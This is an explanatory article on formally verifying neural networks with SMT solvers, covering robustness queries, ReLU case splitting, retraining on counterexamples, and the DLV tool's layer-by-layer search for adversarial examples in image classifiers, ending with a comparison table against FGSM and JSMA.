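# Checking neural networks with SMT solvers and retraining them on the counterexamples

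## What is checked, and how a solver checks it

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves on every input in a stated set. One of its main tools is the SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether any choice of values makes a logical formula containing arithmetic true. Given a network and a rule the network should obey, the solver searches for an input that breaks the rule. If it shows that no such input exists, it has proved the rule. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) traces the approach to work by Pulina and Tacchella in 2010.

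An input that breaks the rule can also be used as a training example once someone gives it the correct label. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) lists the same 2010 work among the methods that add such failures to the training data. Whether retraining removes the known failures is a separate question from whether it makes the network more robust to failures that nobody has found yet.

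### Networks, adversarial examples and distances

A feed-forward network is a stack of layers, each of which passes its results only to the next. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) defines a layer by a weight matrix A, a bias vector b and an activation function f, which together turn an input vector x into f(Ax + b). A neuron's activation is its value for a given input, and a layer's activation is the values of all its neurons. Most of the work below uses the ReLU activation function, max(0, z). A ReLU is active when z is positive and outputs z; otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. A classifier usually has one output per class and assigns each input to the class with the highest output. With two classes, a single output and a threshold are enough.

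It is hard to tell what a network computes by reading its weights. Bollig gives two tiny networks of the same shape, with three ReLUs each. One computes exactly the larger of its two inputs. The other has weights such as 0.33 and −1.03, and returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93, so it seems to approximate the maximum. Suppose we want to know whether it stays within 1 of the true maximum for all inputs between 0 and 100. More trial runs could find a failure, but no number of successful runs would prove that there are none.

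For image classifiers the best-known failure is the adversarial example, a slightly changed input that gets a different class. "Slightly" needs a number. Write δ for the change, with one entry per pixel. Three distances are in common use:

- L1 adds up the sizes of all the entries of δ.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.
- L∞ (L-infinity) is the size of the largest single entry.

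They can disagree about which of two changes is smaller. The 2021 textbook shows a handwritten 7 next to a brighter copy and a copy with a stray dot. The 7 comes from MNIST, a standard set of digit images with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels each. Suppose pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the brightening adds 0.1 to every pixel, and the dot turns one black pixel white.

| Change | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
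| Every pixel brighter by 0.1 | 78.4 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| One pixel from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The dot is a much smaller change than the brightening under L1 and L2, but a much larger one under L∞. A proof of robustness at an L∞ distance of 0.1 covers the brighter 7 but not the dot.

All three distances stand in for human judgement. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) includes that judgement in its definition, which requires that a person would still put the changed input in the original class. No solver can check that condition, so in practice a small radius replaces it. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) explains that a proof for a tiny radius reveals little about the network's real robustness, while an "adversarial" image found within a large radius may really belong to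 another class.

### The formula and its negation

Local robustness is the property that every input within a given distance of one chosen input gets the same class. With x₀ for the chosen input and ε for the distance, it reads:

for every x′: if ‖x′ − x₀‖ ≤ ε, then class(x′) = class(x₀)

The property concerns only one neighbourhood. It can hold around an image that the network misclassifies, and the proof then shows that the network gives the same wrong label throughout the neighbourhood. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) avoids this by requiring that label to be correct.

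An SMT solver looks for a single assignment of values that makes a formula true. If it received the condition "x′ is near x₀ and keeps its class", it could succeed at once by returning x₀ itself, which would prove nothing. So the query has to be the negation of the property:

there is an x′ with ‖x′ − x₀‖ ≤ ε and class(x′) ≠ class(x₀)

SAT (satisfiable) means that such an x′ exists. The solver returns it as a counterexample, an input within the allowed set on which the network violates the property. UNSAT (unsatisfiable) means that no such x′ exists, so the property holds. This convention is standard, though it can look backwards to a newcomer because the "negative" answer is the good one. The annual competition for these tools also uses it, with specification files that describe counterexamples (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition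 (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

*A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes the usual encoding, which joins constraints for the network to the negated property. Each neuron contributes a linear equation for the weighted sum z that enters it. Each ReLU with output r then contributes a choice between two cases:

(z ≤ 0 and r = 0) or (z > 0 and r = z)

For a classifier with ten classes, the violation is a choice among nine alternatives, one for each wrong class whose output could come out on top. The neighbourhood is easiest to write in L∞, where each pixel needs just two inequalities, an upper and a lower limit. L1 needs some extra variables but stays linear. L2 brings in squares, and the textbook warns that once a formula contains polynomials the best known general algorithms become doubly exponential in the worst case. (Most encodings also assume exact real numbers, while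 computers round, which can matter in borderline cases.)

### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with one input x, two ReLUs and the score

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

The class is A when y is above 0 and B otherwise. At the chosen input, x = 0.5, y = 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, so the class is A. The task is to check whether the network is locally robust there at distance 0.4.

The query is to find an x between 0.1 and 0.9 with y ≤ 0. Every x in this range is positive, so ReLU(x) is always active and equals x. ReLU(2x − 1) switches state at x = 0.5, so the solver splits the query into two cases, one with this ReLU active and one with it inactive.

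When ReLU(2x − 1) is inactive, x is between 0.1 and 0.5 and y = x, so y is at least 0.1. When it is active, x is between 0.5 and 0.9 and y = x − (2x − 1) = 1 − x, so y is again at least 0.1. The two cases cover every x from 0.1 to 0.9, and neither allows y ≤ 0, so the answer is UNSAT.

At distance 0.6 the range grows to −0.1 ≤ x ≤ 1.1, so ReLU(x) is no longer always active. Two ReLUs with two states each make four cases.

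| ReLU(x) | ReLU(2x − 1) | Inputs in this case | y | Can y be 0 or less? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | above 0, up to 0.5 | x | no |
| active | active | above 0.5, up to 1.1 | 1 − x | yes, from x = 1 on |
| inactive | inactive | −0.1 to 0 | 0 | yes, everywhere |
| inactive | active | none | none | no |

The solver returns SAT with, say, x = 1.1, where y = 1.1 − 1.2 = −0.1. Anyone can confirm this by running the network once. An UNSAT answer has no such quick check, so anyone who uses it has to trust the solver.

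The choice of x = 1.1 is somewhat arbitrary, because every input from 1 to 1.1 and from −0.1 to 0 is also a counterexample. Boetius and colleagues distinguish an early-exit verifier, which stops at the first counterexample it finds, from an optimal one, which returns the worst. Here x = 1.1 happens to be the worst, since y is lowest there. The table also gives the exact minimum distance from the chosen input to a counterexample, which is 0.5 because the nearest counterexamples are x = 0 and x = 1, where y is exactly 0.

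### Why n ReLUs can mean 2ⁿ cases

Once every ReLU has a fixed state, only linear equations and inequalities remain, and standard linear programming handles those quickly. But each ReLU has two possible states, so n ReLUs give 2ⁿ cases. A network with 300 ReLUs, very small by current standards, has about 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that general-purpose solvers given the plain two-case encoding run into this exponential growth in practice.

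The example shows the two main ways to avoid checking every combination. At distance 0.4, simple bounds on x showed that ReLU(x) could only be active, which halved the work before any split. At distance 0.6, one of the four combinations was impossible because x cannot be both below 0 and above 0.5. A good solver puts much of its effort into finding such facts early, since one contradiction near the start of the search can rule out an enormous number of cases.

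No known trick works every time, because the problem is NP-complete. The score in the example is close to a standard device for building hard cases. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) uses the condition x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0, which for x between 0 and 1 holds only at the two ends. This condition makes a numerical input act as a true-or-false variable, and with enough of these variables a ReLU network can represent any Boolean formula. The paper builds 96 test problems this way.

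Checking a single case takes less computation. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) searches only the region around the chosen input where every ReLU keeps the state it has at that input, which requires just one linear program per wrong class. Any adversarial example this search finds is real, but finding none does not rule out adversarial examples in the other 2ⁿ − 1 cases.

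### Verifiers and falsifiers

A sound verifier never reports a property as proved when it is false. A complete verifier, given enough time, always either proves the property or returns a real counterexample. If it reaches its time limit first, the property remains undecided. Boetius and colleagues use "verifier" only for tools that are both sound and complete.

Interval arithmetic is a simple method that is sound but not complete. It tracks only the lowest and highest value each quantity can take. In the example at distance 0.4, ReLU(x) lies between 0.1 and 0.9 and ReLU(2x − 1) between 0 and 0.8, so the method's lower bound for y is 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7. This bound is correct but too low to prove robustness, and the real minimum is 0.1. The bound is loose because the method ignores that both terms depend on the same x, and so combines a low value of one with a high value of the other that can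 never occur together. At a general distance ε (up to 0.5) the lower bound is 0.5 − 3ε, so the method can prove robustness only below a distance of 1/6, although the network is robust at every distance below 1/2. Kaulen and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to use incomplete bounds inside a search that keeps splitting the problem. This restores completeness but takes much more computation.

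A falsifier, such as a gradient attack, searches quickly for counterexamples but cannot prove that none exist. A gradient attack follows the slope of the score downhill, and it can get stuck. Suppose that the boundary between the classes lay at y = −0.05 instead of 0, with the distance still 0.6. A search that moves left from x = 0.5 gets stuck at x = 0, because the score stays at 0 from there on, and it misses the counterexample to the right, at x = 1.1. Falsifiers are still useful because they need much less computation than verifiers. *SpecRepair* (2021), a method for repairing networks, runs a falsifier first and uses a verifier only when the falsifier finds nothing.

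### Four ways to retrain

Fine-tuning on counterexamples trains an already trained network further on data that include stored counterexamples with their correct labels. The stored set stays the same while the weights change. For example, *A constrained optimization approach to improve robustness of neural networks* (2024) adjusts a trained network to a given set of adversarial data.

Adversarial training generates new adversarial examples against the current network throughout training. The generator is normally a falsifier, so the loss it finds may be lower than the true worst case, and Kaulen and colleagues note that the trained network comes with no guarantee.

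Counterexample-guided repair is a loop that verifies the network, changes its weights to remove the counterexample found, and verifies again. If the network passes the last check, the property is proved for that network, but Boetius and colleagues could not show that the loop always ends for neural networks.

Certified training minimises a proved bound on the worst-case loss over a neighbourhood of inputs, and the leading methods compute that bound with interval arithmetic. The bound can overstate the worst-case loss but never understates it.

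### Four measures of success

"The retrained network is more robust" can mean very different things depending on the test behind it. From weakest to strongest, the tests are:

1. Accuracy on the counterexamples trained on. A network can score perfectly here by memorising them.
2. Accuracy on held-out counterexamples made against the old network. This rules out plain memorisation, but the inputs still mark the old network's weak points, and retraining may have created new ones.
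3. A fresh attack on the new network. Here the search aims at the weights as they now are, though it may miss failures that exist.
4. A fresh proof, or an exact minimum distance, on the new network. Within the stated limits, nothing can have escaped.

Measure 3 depends heavily on which attack it uses. Bastani and colleagues fine-tuned a digit classifier on adversarial examples from one algorithm. The new network was more robust when measured with that algorithm, but not when measured with their own, more precise search, because it had overfitted to one style of attack.

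Over a whole test set, measure 4 usually appears as verified accuracy (many papers call it certified accuracy), the share of test inputs that are classified correctly and proved locally robust at a stated distance. Accuracy under attack can never be lower than verified accuracy, because no attack succeeds where a proof holds (*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, 2026). The true robust accuracy lies between the two, and the gap consists of inputs that the attack failed to break and the verifier failed to prove robust. The other form of measure 4 is an exact distance for each input. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) uses a verifier to find the closest possible adversarial example, which can be used to evaluate both attacks and defences.

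The small network from before shows how much the measures can differ. Suppose retraining on the counterexample x = 1.1 changes one bias, making the score ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1.2). At x = 1.1 the score is now 1.1 − 1.0 = 0.1, which gives the correct class, A. Held-out counterexamples between 1 and 1.1 are also classified correctly. If all the stored counterexamples came from that side, the repair is a complete success on measures 1 and 2. But x = 0 still gives a score of 0 and class B, and the exact minimum distance is still 0.5.

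## DLV: stepping through the neighbourhood of an image

The queries so far have described a whole network to the solver in one formula. Pulina and Tacchella's early version of this worked only for networks of about six neurons. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) introduced DLV, short for Deep Learning Verification, which avoids the large formula. DLV covers the region around an input with small steps, runs the network at the end of each step and checks whether the class changes. A misclassified input may lie in the gaps between these points, so much of the paper's theory is about when checking the points is enough. The SMT solver mainly helps choose the steps.

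DLV can also take its steps in a hidden layer, changing the activations there instead of the pixels. Huang and colleagues justify this with the common view that deep networks gradually turn images into a representation in which a linear classifier can separate the classes. If that is right, a hidden layer is a better place than the pixels to look for changes that affect the classification.

### Regions and manipulations

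Layer 0 is the input and layer n is the output. An input x has an activation in every layer. In layer 0 this is x itself, and in layer n it determines the class. DLV places a region called ηₖ around the activation of x in layer k. The paper assumes that a human observer would find everything in this region close enough to x to deserve the same class. In practice the region is a box of a stated size.

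Huang and colleagues call a network N generally safe for x and ηₖ if every activation in the region leads to the same class as x. They write this as

N, ηₖ ⊨ x

For k = 0, this is the local robustness of the previous section, except that the region can have any shape instead of being defined by a distance. For a hidden layer, the change occurs at that layer, and only the layers after it process the change.

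The region normally contains infinitely many activations, so DLV explores it in small, user-defined steps called manipulations, which change chosen pixels or activations by a fixed amount. In the tool, each selected neuron p has a span s_p, and a manipulation adds s_p to the neuron's value, subtracts s_p from it or leaves it unchanged. At least one neuron has to change, so d selected neurons give 3^d − 1 manipulations, which is 8 for two neurons and 242 for five. Users can also define their own manipulations to imitate scratches, bad camera angles or weather.

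Every manipulation defines a hyper-rectangle, the box whose opposite corners are the activations before and after the step. In a layer with two neurons, for example, a step from (2, 5) to (3, 6) defines the square in which the first value lies between 2 and 3 and the second between 5 and 6. If only one neuron changes, the box is a line segment.

That one square leaves most of the surroundings of (2, 5) uncovered, because (2, 5) is at its corner. Adding the steps to (1, 6), (1, 4) and (3, 4) gives four squares that form a larger one centred on (2, 5). A set of manipulations is valid at an activation if the activation is an interior point of the union of their boxes, so that the search can leave it in every direction.

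### Ladders

A ladder is a chain of manipulations that starts at the activation of x, never repeats an activation, and continues until the next step would leave the region. In the small network from the previous section, the score is y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) and the chosen input is 0.5. At distance 0.6 and with steps of 0.3, one ladder consists of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.1. It ends there because 1.4 lies outside the region. The classes along it are A, A and B, so 1.1 is a counterexample. At distance 0.4 and with steps of 0.2, the ladder to the right consists of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the ladder to the left consists of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. All five points have class A.

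Huang and colleagues formalise this using total variation, a concept from mathematical analysis. For each ladder, they count the consecutive pairs of activations that differ in class. The total variation of the region is the largest such count over all its ladders (strictly, the supremum). In a region with total variation 0, called a "0-variation", no ladder crosses from one class to another.

A handful of ladders would prove very little, so the definition sets two conditions on the whole collection. It must be complete: wherever a ladder has reached, every valid manipulation from that activation has to start a branch of its own. The ladders then form a tree with the activation of x at its root, and each path from the root to a leaf is one ladder. The collection must also be covering, which means that the boxes along the ladders together contain every activation in ηₖ. If both conditions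 hold and the region is a 0-variation, the network is safe with respect to the manipulations Δₖ:

N, ηₖ, Δₖ ⊨ x

The extra symbol Δₖ narrows the property from general safety, which concerns every activation in the region, to safety with respect to manipulations, which concerns only the activations where some step begins or ends.

Huang and colleagues use the same terms to explain the limits of ordinary attacks. A one-step gradient attack replaces the image x with x + ε·sign(∇J), where ∇J is the slope of the training loss J at x. This is one manipulation in a direction fixed in advance. Repeating the attack produces a longer ladder, which is still a tree without branches and so cannot cover a region. Evolutionary attacks, which mutate and recombine a population of images, cannot cover a region either, so all of these methods are falsifiers.

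### When the ends of a step are enough

Two theorems connect the two kinds of safety. Theorem 1 is the easy direction:

N, ηₖ ⊨ x  implies  N, ηₖ, Δₖ ⊨ x, for any set of manipulations Δₖ

Every activation on a ladder lies in the region, so if the whole region has one class, every ladder does too. The theorem therefore guarantees that a class change on a ladder is a real violation of general safety in that layer, however crude the steps were.

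The opposite direction fails if a step jumps over a pocket of another class. To rule this out, Huang and colleagues define a minimal manipulation. A manipulation is minimal if no finer manipulations can break the step at an intermediate activation whose class differs from the classes at both ends. The two ends may still differ from each other. The definition excludes only a change that a check of the two ends would miss. Theorem 2 then gives the converse:

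N, ηₖ, Δₖ ⊨ x  implies  N, ηₖ ⊨ x, if the manipulations in Δₖ are minimal

Suppose the class never changes along the ladders, yet some activation in the region has a different class from x. Because the ladders are covering, this activation lies in the box of some step, and both ends of that step have the same class as x. But a minimal step cannot contain a class change if both its ends have the same class, so the activation cannot exist.

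DLV's soundness therefore depends on whether the steps are minimal, which is hard to know. In the small network at distance 0.4, steps of 0.2 are minimal, but we know this only because the case split in the previous section showed that the score stays above 0 throughout, which already makes the search unnecessary. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey that reimplements many verifiers in short programs, describes DLV as sound only when its search tree is minimal.

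Image pixels are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so no image lies between two that differ by one grey level in one pixel. A search in such unit steps would therefore be exhaustive, but Huang and colleagues concede that it is impractical. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and letting each one go up a level, go down a level or stay the same gives 3⁷⁸⁴ images, about 10³⁷⁴.

A Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a network's outputs can change as its input moves, can also justify steps larger than one unit. In a two-dimensional grid with spacing 1, no point is more than about 0.71 from the nearest grid point. If the winning class's lead over the others can shrink by at most 2 per unit of distance, and the lead is above 1.42 at every grid point, then no point in between can have another class. In their survey, Huang and colleagues cite later work by Wicker, Wu and others that uses a Lipschitz constant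 to guarantee minimal manipulations.

### Carrying safety back from a deeper layer

DLV addresses the problem of gaps by repeating the search one layer deeper with finer steps. Suppose a neuron in the first hidden layer computes 4x from an input x, and a manipulation in the input layer moves x from 2 to 3, which moves the neuron from 8 to 12. If the hidden layer uses a span of 1, the neuron passes through 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, which correspond to the inputs 2, 2.25, 2.5, 2.75 and 3. If the network assigned inputs between 2.4 and 2.6 to another class, the step in the input layer would miss them, but the hidden layer's steps would reach one at 10.

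A manipulation in layer k − 1 is refinable in layer k if a chain of layer-k manipulations leads from the same starting point to the same end point, as the four steps from 8 to 12 do here. If this holds for all valid manipulations throughout the region ηₖ₋₁, the paper calls Δₖ a "refinement by layer". Theorem 3 applies under that condition:

N, ηₖ, Δₖ ⊨ x  implies  N, ηₖ₋₁, Δₖ₋₁ ⊨ x

If a step in the earlier layer had different classes at its two ends, the chain in the deeper layer would start in one class and finish in another, so it would have to change class along the way. A deeper layer without class changes therefore rules them out in the earlier layer's ladders. The theorem does not work in the other direction. If it did, searching the deeper layer would be pointless.

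The regions have to fit together too. Let φₖ be the function that computes layer k from layer k − 1, and let ψₖ map activations of layer k back to layer k − 1, for instance as the inverse of φₖ. DLV requires

ηₖ₋₁ ⊆ ψₖ(ηₖ)

so that the deeper region, once mapped back, contains all of the earlier one. When ψₖ is the inverse, this condition also carries general safety back a layer: N, ηₖ ⊨ x implies N, ηₖ₋₁ ⊨ x.

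If the finite search finds no class change in layer k and the manipulations there are minimal, Theorem 2 implies general safety for layer k. The condition on the regions then extends general safety back one layer at a time to the input region, which gives N, η₀ ⊨ x. Only the last layer needs minimal manipulations. Huang and colleagues cannot confirm minimality even there, but their steps get finer from layer to layer, and the unit step is a natural lower limit in discrete settings.

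### The algorithm

The user picks an input x and a starting layer, which may be the input layer or a hidden one. DLV then repeats the following steps, with k as the current layer:

1. Choose a region ηₖ around the activation of x. After the starting layer, the region must cover the previous one in the sense just described.
2. Choose a set of manipulations Δₖ. After the starting layer, these must refine the previous ones.
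3. Check whether N, ηₖ, Δₖ ⊨ x holds. If a ladder changes class, report an adversarial example.
4. If no ladder changes class, report that the network is safe for this region and these manipulations, and move on to layer k + 1.

The procedure ends at a layer fixed in advance or when time runs out. The theory doesn't specify how to do the first two steps, and for a network with thousands of neurons per layer, the outcome depends almost entirely on how the tool does them.

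In the starting layer, DLV computes the average activation and selects the neurons whose values lie furthest from it, up to a number the user sets. Huang and colleagues reasoned that an extreme activation represents explicit knowledge about the image, so changing it is more likely to change the class. The region allows each selected neuron to move by s_p × m_p in either direction, where m_p is the number of spans that fit between the centre and the edge. All other neurons keep their values. Huang and colleagues also tried selecting neurons by computing derivatives over several layers, but this worked less well in their experiments. When they selected neurons by distance from the average, they often found an adversarial example quickly by changing only a dozen or so neurons in a layer of thousands.

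For each neuron selected in one layer, the tool considers the neurons in the next layer that take it as an input and selects the one whose value is furthest from that layer's average. The number of selected neurons therefore never grows from one layer to the next, but it may shrink when two neurons lead to the same successor.

### What the SMT solver does

DLV expresses the links between neighbouring layers as formulas in linear real arithmetic and checks them with Z3, a general-purpose SMT solver from Microsoft Research.

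| Task | Condition in the formula | Quantifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the region of layer k | Every activation in ηₖ₋₁ also lies in ψₖ(ηₖ) | "for all" |
| Fit the manipulations of layer k | For every activation in ηₖ₋₁ and every manipulation there, a suitable chain of steps exists in layer k | "for all" and "there exists" |
| Check for class changes within layer k | Values exist in the earlier layers that produce a given hidden activation | "there exists" only |

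The queries in the previous section used only "there exists" quantifiers. A "for all" in front means the condition has to hold for infinitely many activations at once, which is usually much harder to decide.

DLV solves the region task by starting with a small region in layer k and enlarging it until the formula holds. This must happen eventually because a large enough region always exists. SAT and UNSAT mean something different here than in the previous section. A satisfied formula is the desired result, because it confirms that the deeper region is large enough.

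Huang and colleagues could have had Z3 find suitable manipulations using the exact definition of refinement, but they found that this easily led to tiny spans and an unacceptable amount of checking afterwards. The tool therefore uses a weaker condition with a precision ε. The end point of the earlier manipulation only has to fall in the box between two consecutive activations of the chain in layer k, provided these are at most ε apart, rather than coincide with the end of the chain.

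In the earlier example, the neuron had to go from 8 to 12. With a span of 3, the chain goes through 8, 11 and 14 and skips 12. This chain fails the exact definition but meets the weaker one if ε is at least 3, since 12 lies between 11 and 14. Another variable, h, limits the number of steps in the chain, and the tool adjusts h and the spans until Z3 confirms the formula.

The short version of DLV in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* chooses the spans without a solver. It calculates from the weights how far each neuron could move when any single input changes by the previous layer's step size, then multiplies the largest of these movements by a factor between 0 and 1. For the neuron 4x, an input step of 1 causes a movement of 4, and a factor of 0.25 gives a span of 1. This is much simpler than using a solver, but it does not guarantee that the search tree is minimal. The program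 therefore reports that a property holds only when interval arithmetic has proved it, and uses the stepping only to look for counterexamples.

### From a hidden activation back to an image

After DLV manipulates the activations in a hidden layer, it has their new values but no corresponding image. It needs an image to find the class and to show as a counterexample if the class is wrong.

The tool works backwards through the functions ψₖ, ψₖ₋₁, …, ψ₁, reconstructing one layer at a time until it reaches an input. For piecewise linear layers, such as those with ReLUs, Z3 searches for suitable values. For sigmoids (smooth S-shaped activation functions), the tool can apply the inverse directly. The tool then runs the network forward on the reconstructed image and reads off the class.

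Several images may produce the same activation in layer k. For instance, a ReLU outputs 0 for every negative input. Everything after layer k depends only on that layer's activation, so the network assigns all these images the same class, and any of them can be used.

The region ηₖ may be larger than it needs to be, so a class change in layer k can correspond to an image outside the input region η₀. Such an image is not a counterexample to the safety of η₀, so Huang and colleagues require a check that at least one of the matching images lies in η₀. If the search began in a hidden layer and the user never specified an input region, any image that produces the activation and gets a different class is enough.

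*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* describes this as two conditions on a hidden activation. The remaining layers must assign it a wrong class, and an allowed input must produce it. The survey's program checks the class first and searches for an input only if the class is wrong. The search uses mixed-integer linear programming, a form of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers, to find the closest matching input by L∞ distance. This order saves work because most activations are classified correctly and never need an image, whereas the original tool reconstructs an image for every activation it checks.

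### Dividing the search into features

Even with coarse steps, a complete tree of ladders is far too large. In its experiments on digits, DLV selects up to 150 neurons in the first hidden layer, with a span of 1 and a region that reaches one span in each direction. Each neuron can then take three values, which gives up to 3¹⁵⁰ combinations, or about 4 × 10⁷¹.

To cut this down, Huang and colleagues divide the selected neurons into small groups called features, which don't overlap and together make up the whole region. The name comes from the idea that a picture contains a few distinct elements, such as a dog's eyes and ears or the red frame of a street sign, and a network represents them separately. In practice, the tool forms the groups with the same rule it uses to select neurons, distance from the layer's average, so a group need not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

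The crucial assumption is that features are independent, so that DLV can manipulate them one at a time and in any order. The tool takes one activation for each feature and checks that it has the same class as x. It then explores the neurons of that feature while all the others keep their values. If the features contain d₁, d₂, …, dₘ neurons, the paper puts the saving as follows:

one search of size O(2^(d₁ + d₂ + … + dₘ)) becomes m searches of sizes O(2^d₁), O(2^d₂), …, O(2^dₘ)

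For the digits, the neurons are divided into 30 features of five neurons each. With three values per neuron, each feature has 3⁵ = 243 combinations, so searching the features separately means checking 30 × 243 = 7,290 combinations. The reduction from 4 × 10⁷¹ comes entirely from assuming that the features are independent. If the class changes only when neurons from two different features change together, separate searches will miss that class change.

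For all five of the paper's networks, the span and the number of spans are set to 1, and the number of features is calculated by division.

| Network | Starting layer | Neurons selected, at most | Precision ε | Neurons per feature | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points above or below a curve | 0 | 2 | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1 | 150 | 1 | 5 | 30 |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 1 | 500 | 1 | 5 | 100 |
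| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 5 | 200 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 2 | 20,000 | 1 | 5 | 4,000 |

Anyone can try other values by setting them in the configuration.py file of Huang's public code and then running a single Python program.

The survey's short version of DLV goes further and moves only one neuron at a time, treating each neuron as a separate feature. Each neuron then needs only two chains of steps, one up and one down, so 150 neurons need 300 chains.

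DLV also offers two ways to search the features. Single-path search uses the heuristic to assign each activation one feature, the most explicit one, then explores that feature and continues from there, so it follows a single route. Multi-path search uses Monte Carlo tree search, a general method best known from game-playing programs. It samples many routes, partly at random, and takes more samples from branches that have looked promising so far. It can try routes that the heuristic would never choose, but it needs more computation. If it stops before visiting every branch and has found no counterexample, the unvisited branches may still contain one.

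A successor called DeepGame focuses on choosing the search route. Huang and colleagues' survey describes the search as a game in which one player selects a feature and the other changes the image within that feature. The aim is to find an adversarial example as close as possible to the original image. Monte Carlo tree search gives an upper bound on the smallest distance from the original to an adversarial example, since that distance can be no larger than the distance to any example the search finds. Other search algorithms give a lower bound, and the two bounds approach each other as the program runs.

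### A two-dimensional example

The first network in the table classifies points in a plane as above or below a given curve. It has two inputs, three hidden layers of 20 ReLUs each and two outputs. Huang and colleagues trained it on 5,000 sample points, and its accuracy is above 99%.

The chosen input is x = (3.59, 1.11). DLV starts in the input layer with a region of plus or minus 1 in both directions:

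η₀ = [2.59, 4.59] × [0.11, 2.11]

The span is also 1, so every manipulation goes straight from the centre to the edge of this square. Two inputs allow 3² − 1 = 8 manipulations. Together with the centre they give nine points, whose first coordinate is 2.59, 3.59 or 4.59 and whose second is 0.11, 1.11 or 2.11. The network assigns all nine to the same class. No ladder changes class, so

N, η₀, Δ₀ ⊨ x

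and DLV reports the network safe for this region and these manipulations. But the class does change inside the square, in a part that contains none of the nine points. The network is therefore not generally safe, and by Theorem 2 the steps of length 1 cannot have been minimal.

DLV now moves to the first hidden layer and selects two of its 20 neurons, numbers 17 and 19. The region in this layer has to cover the square from the input layer, so it extends 3.6 in either direction for neuron 17 and 3.52 for neuron 19. The manipulations are much finer than the earlier ones because they have to refine them to within a precision of 0.1.

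Mapping these steps back to the plane is easy to picture. When both neurons are active, each value is a linear function of the two coordinates, so a pair of values gives two linear equations with two unknowns. These normally have exactly one solution. A regular grid of values for the two neurons therefore becomes a slanted grid of points in the plane, with some points in the gaps between the original nine. One of them has the other class:

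N, η₁, Δ₁ ⊭ x

This agrees with Theorem 3, which carries safety back from the hidden layer to the input layer and never forward.

A finer grid in the input layer could have worked just as well here. Steps of 0.1 would have given 21 × 21 = 441 points instead of nine, which a laptop can check in an instant. But this refinement multiplies the number of points by seven for each input, so for a digit image with 784 inputs it would multiply the number by 7^784.

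## What DLV found and what its safe verdicts cover

Huang and colleagues also ran DLV on four image classifiers, using a laptop with 8 GB of memory. The largest had about 138 million parameters. At the time, solvers that put a whole network into one formula could handle only a few hundred ReLUs. DLV found adversarial examples for all four classifiers. It also reported some images as safe, but in a much narrower sense than the usual one.

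### Adversarial examples in four image networks

The MNIST network has 600,810 parameters and is more than 99% accurate. DLV started in its first hidden layer, which has 21,632 neurons, and could change at most 150 of them, each by 1 in either direction. For most digits, it found a class change by altering at most 100 neurons, and for some, at most 30. This took up to several minutes per digit. In tests with a limit of 40 neurons, DLV worked through every layer, found no class change and reported the network safe.

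The CIFAR-10 network has 1,250,858 parameters. For one photograph, Huang and colleagues raised the limit 20 neurons at a time. DLV reported the photograph safe at every limit from 25 to 125, but at 145 the network classified the changed version as a truck. With up to 500 neurons, finding an adversarial example took from a few seconds to 20 minutes. People could see the changes in these pictures.

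VGG16, the network with 138 million parameters, sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. DLV started in its second layer and could change 20,000 of that layer's 3,211,264 neurons. VGG16 classified one street sign as a "bird house" after DLV changed 6,346 neurons, or 0.2% of the layer. DLV reported another street sign safe for changes to all 20,000 neurons.

On German traffic signs, DLV's multi-path search took about 20 minutes to alter a stop sign so that the network classified it as a speed limit of 30 with confidence 0.79. The network had classified the original correctly with confidence 1.0. Altering a speed limit of 80 took only seconds, and the network classified the result as a limit of 30 with confidence 0.99. A system that requests help only when confidence is low would not have flagged the second error.

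### Comparison with FGSM and JSMA

Huang and colleagues compared DLV with two well-known attacks. FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, is the one-step gradient attack from the previous section, where ε sets the size of the change to each pixel. JSMA, the Jacobian saliency map attack, calculates how strongly each pixel affects the score of a chosen wrong class and changes the most influential pixels. It repeats this until the predicted class changes or it reaches a set limit.

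The test used 500 random MNIST digits. DLV followed a single path, starting in the first hidden layer. The average distances include only the successful attacks.

| Method | Setting | Success rate | Average L1 | Average L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ε = 0.1 | 17.5% | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| FGSM | ε = 0.2 | 70.9% | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| FGSM | ε = 0.4 | 97.2% | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| DLV | up to 75 neurons | 52.3% | 0.04 | 0.19 |
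| DLV | up to 150 neurons | 79% | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| DLV | up to 450 neurons | 98% | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| JSMA | θ = 0.1 | 92% | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| JSMA | θ = 0.4 | 99% | 0.02 | 0.11 |

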